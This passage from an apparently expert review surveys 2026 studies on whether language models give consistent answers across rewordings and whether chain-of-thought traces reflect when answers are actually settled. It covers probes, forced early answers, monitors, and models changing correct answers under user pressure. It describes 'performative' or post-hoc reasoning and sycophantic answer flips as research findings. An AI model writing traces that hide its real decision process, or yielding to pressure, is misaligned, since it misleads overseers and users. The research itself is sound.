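TruthfulQA gives a more favourable result for thinking. Its answers have three possible grades, so the prediction is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the whole set have different grades. With thinking off, actual disagreement between wordings was 24–37% of that prediction. With thinking on, it was 17–29%, and the ratio fell at every size except 32B, where it stayed the same. Accuracy on all versions rose sharply too. Qwen3-8B got 47.4% of the original questions right and 31.9% right in every wording with thinking off, against 72.9% and 61.5% with thinking on. (The paper prints two incompatible figures for the same measure on the maths sets, such as 62.3% and 83.5% for Qwen3-8B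 on GSM8K with thinking off, so I would not rely on either.)

The TruthfulQA results cover 21–41% fewer questions with thinking on than with thinking off, probably because the researchers accepted a grade only if at least three of four judge models agreed on it. If the judges disagreed mostly about borderline answers, dropping those would make responses given after thinking look more consistent than they were.

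Faulty paraphrases may have caused some of the remaining disagreement. Strong models lost similar amounts of accuracy on reworded GSM8K problems: 4.3 points for GPT-4.1, 4.9 for GPT-4o, and 4.8 for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. This similarity would be odd if each model had its own sensitivities, but it would make sense if some paraphrases left out a condition or changed what the problem asked. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini.

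Under deterministic decoding, even an extra comma in the prompt can change an early word in a long trace, and everything after it builds on that word. Two wordings can then get different answers just as two random runs of one wording can, so the difference isn't evidence that the model understood them differently. Applying the corrected flip rate to two wordings instead of two readouts would remove this effect, but only if the researcher samples several answers to each wording. The problem matters most for reasoned answers, because a long trace has more places where a chance change in a word can alter the answer.

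### Scoring a robot under different instructions

When reasoning leaves accuracy unchanged, it does not reliably make answers more consistent across wordings. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, had vision-language models rate each robot's progress on its task from 1 to 5 in 2,390 recordings. They described each task in several wordings, 21,673 in all, and discarded any paraphrase that at least one of three checking models flagged as different in meaning. Their main measure is the share of recordings that get a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. For example, one model gave the same recording a 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and a 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

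These contradictions were more common in the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B than in its instruction-tuned version, and more common in Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on than with it off. The average error against human scores was about the same either way, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more consistent but Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent. The two Qwen versions also had different training, so that comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than the others. Madur's ten reworded moral scenarios are too few to add much evidence.

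The construction account is one explanation. How far a robot has got with a half-finished task is partly a matter of judgment. The model might focus on where the radish ended up if its trace begins from the word "place", but count the grasp as progress if it begins from "pick". The rates alone can't confirm this, because random differences between traces would also raise them.

A model can also give consistent answers that are wrong. When the paraphrases only swapped in synonyms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave contradictory answers on 5% of recordings, the lowest rate among the general-purpose models, but its average score was about one point away from the human score. Gemini 3 Flash gave contradictory answers on 27% and was the most accurate of those models, with an error of 0.68.

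Jeung and colleagues also averaged each model's scores over several extra rewordings of an instruction, which reduced both the contradictions and the average error. If a model's scores scatter around a better estimate than any single wording produces, the average over many wordings may measure its belief better than one direct answer or one answer after chain-of-thought.

### Preferences that should rise together

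Consistency also applies to choices between different kinds of things. If someone would rather have an ordinary generator than a free holiday, they should also prefer an excellent generator to that holiday. This test needs no correct answer, so accuracy can't inflate the result.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built 100 "ladders" to test it. Each ladder has seven versions of one outcome, from the least to the most desirable. They kept a ladder only if GPT-5.5 could put its seven versions, shuffled and unlabelled, back in the intended order, and if it passed two further checks. They then had each model choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, with the order of the two options reversed in half of the trials. This gives seven win rates for each ladder and alternative, and a model is consistent if they never fall on the way up:

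p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

Each model produced 3,000 of these curves. With reasoning off, the model was instructed to reply with only "A" or "B" and was limited to 10 tokens, so these were direct answers. The table shows the share of curves that never fell and the share with a statistically reliable upward trend.

| Model | Never falls, off → on | Reliable upward trend, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
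| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

Reasoning made all three sizes of GPT-5.4 much more consistent, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than the full-size model without it. Reasoning helped Opus and Nemotron slightly and made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

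Models asked to compare two versions from the same ladder chose the better one about 97% of the time, usually even without reasoning. So a failure to see which version is better doesn't explain the falls in the curves. A large enough fall means a model prefers the fifth version to the fourth, the fourth to the holiday, and the holiday to the fifth. No ranking of the three fits those choices, so at least one choice can't reflect a stable preference.

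But the measure counts flat curves as consistent. A model that always answered "A" would score 100%, because each pair is also shown in reverse order, so the win rate would be exactly half at every step. The models were usually more decisive, with win rates near 0 or 1, but their curves can still be flat. If a model prefers every version of an outcome to some alternative, the win rate is 1 at every step. That is coherent, but it doesn't show whether the model would respond to a better version. The curves of Opus 4.6, the most consistent model in the table, were notably flat, and reasoning reduced the share of curves with a reliable upward trend in all six models. Some of the gain in consistency may therefore come from reasoning making choices more lopsided.

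Other measures suggest that reasoning, besides flattening the curves, made Nano's choices follow the ladder somewhat more closely and reflect firmer likes and dislikes among the alternatives. The closest curve without reversals explained 85% of the variation in Nano's win rates with reasoning off and 93% with it on. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to 80% of the choices and used it to predict the rest. Its AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.85 to 0.94 with reasoning on. When they shuffled the steps of the ladder so that only the identity of the alternative could help, the AUC also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68.

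The length limits are another reason for caution. Ajayi and colleagues set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to high but capped its output at 150 to 200 tokens, and they dropped any reply from which they couldn't extract an answer. If the cap also covered the hidden reasoning, replies that needed more thought would have been cut off, leaving mainly the easy choices. The three other models in the table had a cap of 3,000 tokens, and their scores changed by only +4, +2 and −9 points. It could be a coincidence that all the large gains are in the family with the tight cap, but the test needs to be repeated with a higher cap before the GPT-5.4 results can be generalised.

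The paper concludes that reasoning brings out an order already in the model's values rather than creating one. Its main evidence is that reasoning helped most in the areas where models were already fairly consistent. GPT-5.4's consistency rose from 56% to 90% on outcomes about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. The first area contains four ladders and the second contains one, so a few unusual items could easily explain the contrast. The pattern was the opposite across the sizes of GPT-5.4, where Nano was the least consistent and gained the most.

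### The order of the options

A model may also change its answer because the options appear in a different order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tests this with financial portfolios. A typical question offers one portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The model must choose with a single token, so every answer is direct.

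The twelve models in the test always preferred a portfolio that was better on return and risk, and they rarely made circular choices (transitivity scores ran from 0.857 to 1). But when the researchers offered two identical portfolios under different labels, most models scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means giving both labels the same probability. All but one of the open models leaned towards the first option. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two also often shifted the odds between the original pair.

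These results make sense if a model's log-odds for an option are the sum of a preference and a bonus for position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model prefers portfolio X to portfolio Y by 0.5 and gives whichever comes first a bonus of 2. The log-odds for X are then 2.5 when it comes first, so the model chooses it 92% of the time, and −1.5 when it comes second, so the model chooses it 18% of the time. If the preference were 5, the model would choose X at least 95% of the time in either order. Position matters only when the model is nearly indifferent, so a direct answer to a close question may depend mainly on the order of the options. Averaging the log-odds over both orders recovers the preference of 0.5, and Buchanan and Foster make a correction of this kind before they estimate how much risk each model will accept.

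Buchanan and Foster say they measure the preference a model has before it reasons, and they leave the effects of longer deliberation mostly to later work. When the options are identical, comparing their content in a chain-of-thought can't remove position bias, because the model still has to pick a letter. Any bias that remains in that case is harmless, because both choices lead to the same outcome. A more useful test would offer two slightly different portfolios in both orders, with and without chain-of-thought, and check whether the small difference is enough to decide the answer after reasoning.

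### Consistency as evidence of belief

The working definition of belief requires a stable tendency, so an answer that changes whenever the question is reworded is poor evidence of belief. If a model gives the same substantive answer to many wordings, the answer must come from something common to all of them, and a belief is the obvious candidate.

An answer can stay the same across rewordings for reasons other than belief. A model may always pick the first option or always decline to answer. A model that agrees with whatever a question suggests will also look consistent until someone asks the question in reverse. Answers after chain-of-thought can have a subtler bias, a stock argument that the model repeats. If a model opens every trace about the teammate's credit with a paragraph on the importance of honesty, it will probably say "tell the manager" in any wording, and its answers will look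 steadier than direct answers that vary with the phrasing. Rewording can't show whether the model has weighed this case or only recognised the kind of question.

Changing the facts can help show whether the model is repeating a stock argument or expressing a real view. The researcher might add that the teammate asked not to be named, or that the manager already knows who did the work. If the verdict and argument stay the same, the model is probably reacting to the type of dilemma. If they change in a sensible direction, the apparent stock argument may be a real view about honesty, since people also tend to express such views in much the same words each time. A good test of belief therefore checks that the answer stays the same when only the wording changes and that it changes when the content does. The ladders combine both ideas, because a better version of an outcome should never make a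 model want it less. The portfolio tests also combine them.

Inconsistency is also weaker evidence against a belief than it seems. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions right in the original wording, and of those it missed, it answered 20.4% correctly in at least one other wording. Faghih and colleagues argue that it must have had the information but failed to retrieve it from some wordings, since a correct answer to an open question is very hard to guess. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that models store facts they can't always recall. The argument is weaker for questions with few plausible answers, such as a year or a country, because each rewording gives the model another chance to guess right.

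Training can also produce consistency directly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards a chosen attitude to risk, and the model then showed that attitude on portfolios it had not seen in training. Its score for treating identical portfolios equally rose from 0.84 to 0.99. By the working definition, the trained attitude is as much the model's own as the one it replaced, even though the researchers chose it. So we can't tell from a steady answer how the model came to hold a view, or whether it reported an existing view in its chain of thought or worked the view out there. If the question has a definite answer, we would expect steady reasoned answers in either case.

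## When the answer becomes fixed during the reasoning

A model that gives the same answer after reasoning, however the question is worded, may have had that answer before it started reasoning or may have worked it out each time. To find out which, researchers pick points along the reasoning trace and try to determine what the model would answer at each one.

### Cutting the trace short

Early answering comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The procedure has five steps:

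1. The model writes a full trace of n steps and gives its final answer.
2. For each i from 0 to n, the researcher keeps the first i steps, deletes the rest and makes the model answer.
3. The researcher notes whether this forced answer matches the final one.
4. After doing this for many traces, the researcher plots the share of matches against the share of the trace kept.
5. The score is the area between this curve and the 100% line, called the area over the curve.

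An area of 0 above the curve means that the forced answer always matches the final answer, even with no trace, as the reporting account predicts. In an invented example, the forced answer matches 40% of the time with no trace, 50% with a quarter of it, 60% with half, 90% with three quarters and 100% with all of it. Joining these points with straight lines leaves an area of 0.325 above the curve. The area can't reach 1, because a model that guesses among five options until the last step still matches a fifth of the time. Areas from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not quite comparable.

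Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 traces per question from a model with 175 billion parameters. The traces averaged about four sentences.

| Test | Area, trace cut short | Area, mistake added | Accuracy, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
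| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
| ARC, harder questions | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
| ARC, easier questions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

The area measures how much the trace influences the answer, not how much it improves accuracy. On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point.

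For the third column, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace so that it contained an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of people owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so the answer was 7.2%. The altered sentence said 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

Adding mistakes to the trace produced a larger area than cutting it short on all eight tests. On the easier ARC questions, the model almost never needed the trace, but a faulty one could still mislead it. So a small area from cutting the trace shows that the model would give the same answer without its normal reasoning, but not that it would ignore a trace with different content.

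The researchers also paraphrased the beginning of each trace and let the model finish it. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the model was probably not storing useful information in its exact choice of words.

Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion model did. Models smaller than 13 billion gained little or nothing from a trace, probably because they could not reason well enough to use one. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, the answer also changed less often in larger models and on easier sums. This fits the limits on a single pass, since a more capable model can do more of the work before it writes anything. How early an answer is fixed therefore depends on both the model and the question.

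### Three ways to read the answer early

Current reasoning models produce far longer traces. Boppana and colleagues compared three methods of predicting the final answer from an unfinished trace, using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

The first was the probe, which they trained on traces cut at random points. It combines the network's activity at all the tokens so far. A probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time on MMLU, against 88% for the combined one, so no single token reliably carries the answer. They also used forced answering, closing the thinking block partway through and reading the probabilities of the four option letters. Finally, they gave the unfinished text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor. Its task was to output the answer the text was leaning towards, or "N/A" if there was no clear sign.

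When the probe and the forced answer already match the final answer but the monitor can't name it, the model is writing as if it were undecided, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. On an MMLU question about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the start. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through the four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

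To measure this over many questions, they divided each trace into stretches of 5% and compared how fast each method's accuracy rose:

performativity = average over stretches of |rise in probe accuracy − rise in monitor accuracy|

They fitted a smooth curve to the accuracies before taking the slopes, and repeated the calculation with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
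|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe could predict the final answer well from the beginning. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance, and in R1 they improved together.

The monitor lags partly because it was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. But it had the same instructions on GPQA and didn't lag there, so they can't explain the contrast between the two tests. A weak probe could also make GPQA answers look unsettled. The researchers trained the probe on MMLU, and it was right only 68% of the time on R1's GPQA traces. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave nearly the same result.

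Probe accuracy also depended on model size. Among the distilled versions of R1, the probe for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) started near chance on MMLU and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. The probes for the three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters performed similarly to one another and started higher, and the probe for the full R1 started highest.

Traces often contain phrases such as "wait" or "I just realised", which could be signs of real uncertainty or a habit picked up in training. Boppana and colleagues compared MMLU traces in which the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish (215 of 522 for R1) with the rest. For R1, the confident traces contained 0.020 reversals or reconsiderations per step, and the others contained 0.045. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, 0.053 against 0.096. Boppana and colleagues claim in their abstract that such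 moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, but these figures support only a weaker claim, that they are about twice as frequent per step in the less confident traces. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations also tended to follow a jump in the probe's reading. That pattern did not appear on GPQA, and it changed a lot when the researchers varied the size of the window or of the jump.

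If a model settles on an answer early, it could stop reasoning there. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97%. The abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA. GPQA can have both a large saving and a performativity score of only 0.012 because the score compares only the rates at which the probe and the monitor improve. If both can identify the answer halfway through, the remaining half adds nothing to either, and the score stays near 0.

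### Sudden and gradual changes

A match between two answers is all or nothing, so it misses changes in confidence that don't change the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore tracked the confidence trajectory, which is the probability of the final answer A after each step:

c_i = P(A | q, r₁, …, r_i)

Here q is the question and r₁ to r_i are the steps so far. The probability is normalised over the answer options.

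In the instruction-tuned models, the average trajectory was mostly flat, except on GPQA. Qwen3-32B behaved similarly. QwQ-32B, the other reasoning model, showed larger swings even when its answer did not change. In the distilled models, confidence rose sharply near the end of the trace, often at the last step. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that the distilled models needed the whole trace.

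A model's confidence in its final answer can rise during the reasoning even if the reasoning finds no better grounds for that answer. Suppose that a model ends up saying "yes" in 60% of its traces and "no" in 40%, depending only on which consideration it happens to generate first. If forced to answer before reasoning, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. Its average initial confidence in whichever answer it will eventually give is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. By the end of the reasoning, that confidence is close to 1. The average rises because the researcher tracks each trace's final answer, even though chance determined which answer that was. A rising curve is thus as compatible with construction as with inference. To distinguish them, the researcher needs several traces for each question, to check whether confidence rises towards the same answer in each.

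Averages can also hide how abrupt a change is. If confidence jumps from 0.3 to 1 at a different step in each trace, the average over many traces rises gradually. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looked for such jumps in three families of reasoning models on four reasoning tests by forcing an answer after each step. It reports a sharp transition, often within a single step, after which the probability of the final answer hardly changes. In some combinations of model and test, up to 87% of the reasoning tokens came after that point.

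The position of the jump, as a share of the trace, depended mainly on the model family and less on the difficulty of the task. This is in tension with the contrast between MMLU and GPQA in R1, which suggests that difficulty matters a great deal. Boppana and colleagues' table supports both views, because GPT-OSS scored far higher than R1 on the same GPQA questions. The safer finding is probably that a model first settles on an answer and then goes on writing, sometimes for most of the trace.

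Reasoning sometimes only strengthens a preference the model already had. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a model trained to forecast events. An answer forced before any reasoning matched the model's most common reasoned answer on 67% of questions, and on 56% of those about the first quarter of 2026. For about two thirds of questions, the reasoning trace concentrated probability on the candidate that was already leading. Accuracy was only 1.9 percentage points higher with free reasoning, and the gain was smaller on newer questions. When the forced answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the candidates, so the model seems to have lacked the information and not merely chosen badly.

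These results don't clearly fit any one account. The forecaster has a leading candidate from the start, as the reporting account predicts, but a slight lead over several other candidates is a weak belief at best. If the reasoning trace raises the model's confidence from 40% to 90% without adding information, the model ends up more confident than its evidence warrants.

### When the text states the answer

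A model may settle on an answer at a different point from where it writes the answer down. Li, Yang and colleagues compared these two points in nine open models on seven reasoning tests in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (ICML 2026). They split each trace into steps and used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer from the network's internal activations. They counted the model as committed if this probability was above 0.3, then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two signals matched on 61.9% of steps, averaged over all models and tests.

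If the two signals each switched on once, at unrelated random points in the trace, the average gap between those points would be a third of the trace, so the signals would match on about 67% of steps. The reported average is no better than that.

The scores ranged from 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, to 92% for a 7-billion-parameter distilled model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. But two quirks of the measure could produce extreme scores. It tracks only the correct answer, so a model that never writes that answer and never gives it much probability scores 100%. It also counts the answer as written as soon as the text contains it, even in a remark that the option is probably wrong. The MMLU-Pro scores look suspicious. Four models scored about 90% and the other five between 13% and 25%. Qwen2.5 scored 90% at 7 billion parameters, 19% at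 14 billion and 90% at 32 billion. The timing of a model's reasoning is unlikely to fall and then rise like that with size, so the average of 61.9% probably mixes real gaps in timing with artefacts of the measure.

Li and colleagues also sorted 168,302 mismatches into types. In 58.0%, the text continued while the internal probability of the answer hardly changed. They call these confabulated steps, though they stress that the steps may contribute in ways their measure can't detect. In their best check, they replaced the text of such steps with other text, and accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance variation.

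The distilled versions of Qwen2.5 had about the same average match as the originals at 7 billion parameters (both 72%), a higher one at 14 billion (56% against 50%) and a lower one at 32 billion (56% against 66%). So training on R1's traces did not consistently improve the match between the text and the network. Traces also tended to improve accuracy more where the match was lower, which is a reason not to treat a gain in accuracy as a sign that the text shows when the answer was formed.

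### What a forced answer measures

A trace cut off mid-thought is unfamiliar input, which can make forced answers unreliable, as it can direct ones. Boppana and colleagues found signs of this in the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the second half of the trace, the probe became better at predicting the final answer, while forced answers became worse at it. They suggest that the forced answers relied too heavily on what the model was computing at that moment. For example, a model interrupted while examining option C may answer C without having settled on it.

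This offers a second explanation for the late jump in confidence in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' distilled models. The trace looks interrupted until its last step, so confidence might jump there even if the model had settled on its answer earlier.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tested the effect of interruption more directly, using Qwen3-8B's decisions about whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. With thinking on, the model spoke at 23% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 99% with thinking off. Keeping only the first half of the trace changed 27.7% of the decisions. Replacing the whole trace with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, nearly always towards speaking. Mendi and Bent conclude that much of the effect of cutting comes from the broken format, which pushes the model back towards what it does without thinking.

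Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of format from that of content, though. The filler removes all the reasoning and the cut removes only half, so the filler would probably change more decisions even if format made no difference. The experiment does show that the first half of the trace had some effect, because keeping it prevented about a third of the changes that the filler caused. To isolate the effect of format, a researcher could close a finished trace in the same abrupt way and count how many decisions change.

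Mendi and Bent also applied probes along the trace. A quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, the probes predicted the decision barely better than a simple classifier that used only the words of the conversation (AUC 0.64 to 0.68, against 0.63 for the classifier). At the end of the trace, the AUC reached 0.976. This could mean that the decision becomes fixed very late, but by then the model has usually written its conclusion, so the probe may be detecting that text. The sample was also small, at 196 cases.

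Tests that alter a finished trace have a similar flaw. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models gave the right answer after the first step in under 5% of the cases they eventually got right, and the answer developed over the later steps. But when given a completed trace, models mostly copied the answer written in it instead of following the steps again. Corrupting an early step therefore changes little, even if the model needed that step when it wrote the trace. Li and colleagues' replacement test may have this problem wherever the answer remained in the text. Lanham and colleagues partly avoided it by making the model rewrite everything after the added mistake, including the conclusion.

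Even a perfectly natural interruption would only show what the model would answer now. It would not show where the model is heading. These are two different probabilities:

forced: F_i(a) = P(a | q, r₁, …, r_i, stop)

continued: C_i(a) = Σ P(rest | q, r₁, …, r_i) × P(a | q, r₁, …, r_i, rest)

The continued probability of an answer at step i adds up every way the trace could continue to that answer, weighted by how likely each is. The answer is fixed at step i only if this probability is close to 1. In the Python question, the probe gave B a probability of 90% just before step 38, but the trace ended in another answer. A researcher would have to restart R1 from that point many times to tell whether it nearly always accounts for the difference between the two versions of Python or did so by chance in this trace. Doing this for long traces and large models takes a lot of compute. A probe trained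 on finished traces takes much less, but it only approximates the continued probability, and in this case it was wrong.

A model's forced answer can stay the same throughout its reasoning even when the reasoning includes a real check. Suppose a model immediately answers 19,404 to the sum in the first section, then adds the numbers in a different order and gets the same total. If the second total had been different, the model might have changed its answer, as models sometimes did when Lanham and colleagues added mistakes to their reasoning. To find out whether the check is real, a researcher can give the model a wrong first answer and see whether the reasoning corrects it.

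Lewis-Lim and colleagues add that a flat trajectory doesn't make a trace unfaithful. When they put a hint at an answer into the question, QwQ-32B was often confident in the hinted answer from the start, and its trace sometimes included an explicit statement that it had used the hint. In those cases the trace accurately described where the answer came from, even though it didn't change the answer.

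### From the trace to the answer

So far, we have compared earlier answers with the final answer. But the model can also go wrong between the end of the trace and the final answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested this by challenging a model's answers over eight rounds. The user expressed doubt, appealed to experts or to what most people think, or suggested a wrong answer, but never gave new evidence. After each round, a judge model read only the trace and named the answer the trace reached.

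In one example, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a question about where in the throat tonsillar tissue is found. When the user asked whether it was sure, the model went through the options again in its reasoning and concluded that C was right, but then gave D as its answer.

The table covers three question sets: MT-Consistency (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. The last column shows how often the trace still reached the right answer when the given answer first turned wrong.

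| Questions | Thinking | Answers that turned wrong | Trace still right at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | on | 12.0% | 50.7% |
| MT-Consistency | off | 30.1% | 12.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | on | 17.5% | 50.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 37.1% | 14.6% |
| GSM8K | on | 4.3% | 32.0% |

Multiplying the two columns for MT-Consistency shows that the trace kept the correct answer but the final answer did not in about 6% of cases with thinking on and 4% with it off. The trace also abandoned the correct answer, or reached no clear conclusion, in 6% of cases with thinking on and 26% with it off. Thinking therefore made the model much harder to talk out of a correct answer, and in about half of the remaining failures only the final answer changed.

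The paper argues that reasoning causes this gap, because the gap is much smaller in the same network with thinking off. That is partly true by construction, since a trace and an answer can hardly disagree when the model writes little before answering. The paper's narrower claim is more useful: the gap appears in models with a separate channel for reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the gap was 52.9% for GPT-OSS-20B, which has such a channel, and 22.2% for Gemma 4 31B, which wrote its reasoning in the reply. These figures rest on only 17 and 9 changed answers, respectively.

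The judge could have misread the traces, so the researchers had GPT-4o reread 100 of the cases in which the trace seemed right and the answer wrong. GPT-4o named the same option as the judge in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in one. In some of the 13, the model may have been unsure in the trace as well.

They then measured the probabilities of the option letters in Qwen3-32B at the point between the trace and the answer. The right letter was the most probable in 84% of the cases in which the model went on to give a wrong one. Its average probability was 0.82. A researcher who scores reasoned answers by option probabilities would therefore record the right answer in most of these cases, even though the model's reply was wrong.

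Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that a user's wrong suggestion leads the model away from the right answer as it writes the reply, since the failures were concentrated in rounds that contained one. Chance could explain some of these failures. If the right letter has a probability of 0.82, random sampling will choose another about one time in five, and the analysis covers only cases where the model answered wrongly.

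The trace may not be a better measure of belief than the reply in these cases, even though the pressure falls on the reply. When the researchers made the model rewrite its answer to match the trace's conclusion, the results got worse. Of the rewritten MT-Consistency answers, 56% changed from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right. After several rounds of pressure, the trace also mentions the user's wrong option, and the model may choose that option instead.

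## Reasoning that defends an answer already chosen

When a model settles on an answer early, the reasoning it then writes may give the real grounds for the answer, or it may argue for the answer with whatever seems to support it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues distinguish whether reasoning was written after the answer was settled from whether it accurately explains the answer. Post-hoc reasoning can still correctly describe how the model reached its answer, and reasoning that shapes the answer can leave out something important.

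### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether they could predict a model's final answer before it wrote any reasoning. They used five instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of yes-or-no questions. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible ("Kylian Mbappe went in studs up").

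Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the network's internal state at the colon, the last token before the trace. Such a state is a long list of numbers, so they could average the states over the training questions that the model ended up answering "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, is a direction in the space of internal states. The score of a new question with state x_j is the cosine of the angle between the state and that direction:

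s_j = cos(x_j, w)

This difference-of-means probe consists of two averages and a subtraction, so it has little capacity to solve the questions by itself. In an invented example with two numbers per state, the "yes" average is (3, 1) and the "no" average is (1, 1), so w is (2, 0). A question with state (2.5, 2) scores 0.78, and one with state (1, 2) scores 0.45. The probe works if "yes" questions tend to score higher than "no" questions. The AUC is the chance that a random "yes" question outscores a random "no" question.

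The table gives the AUC on 500 new questions per task. The last column shows how many points of accuracy the five models gained, on average, from a trace.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mean gain from a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 | +1.2 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 | −0.2 |
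| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 | +9.4 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 | +9.7 |

On anachronisms and social acceptability, probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the trace began, and the trace hardly improved accuracy. Both facts fit the reporting account. Probes were weaker on logical deduction, which Cox and colleagues attribute to the models working out those answers while they write. They also note that probes are generally weaker where traces help more.

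The figures fit that explanation only loosely. Traces helped about as much on sports as on logical deduction, yet the sports probes were much stronger. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from its traces (24 points) and also had the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst. Gemma 2 2B was right only 62% of the time with or without a trace, so its answers may have been hard to predict because many were close to guesses. The researchers also chose each probe's layer by its AUC on the test questions, which slightly inflates the scores of the weaker probes.

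They then took 50 correct answers for each model and task, replaced the trace with an ellipsis, and had the model answer again. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. They also had GPT-5 make small edits to each trace so that it implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, the edited traces changed 52–78% of answers, although removing the trace had changed only 2–14%. So the models had an answer to these questions before they reasoned, but usually dropped it when the trace implied the opposite. On social acceptability, the edited traces changed only 10–38% of answers.

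### Pushing the model towards the other answer

A probe can predict an answer without having found anything that causes it. Cox and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal state as it wrote, a method known as steering. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of the probe direction to the state in one layer:

x̃_t = x_t + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The experiment used questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, raising the strength in steps up to 20.

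A large push in any direction can disrupt a model's reasoning, and a model that is only guessing would change about half of its yes-or-no answers. As a baseline, the researchers pushed equally hard in a random direction perpendicular to w. These pushes flipped answers at rates that levelled off around 50%, while pushes along the probe direction flipped more. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes had little effect on the bigger models.

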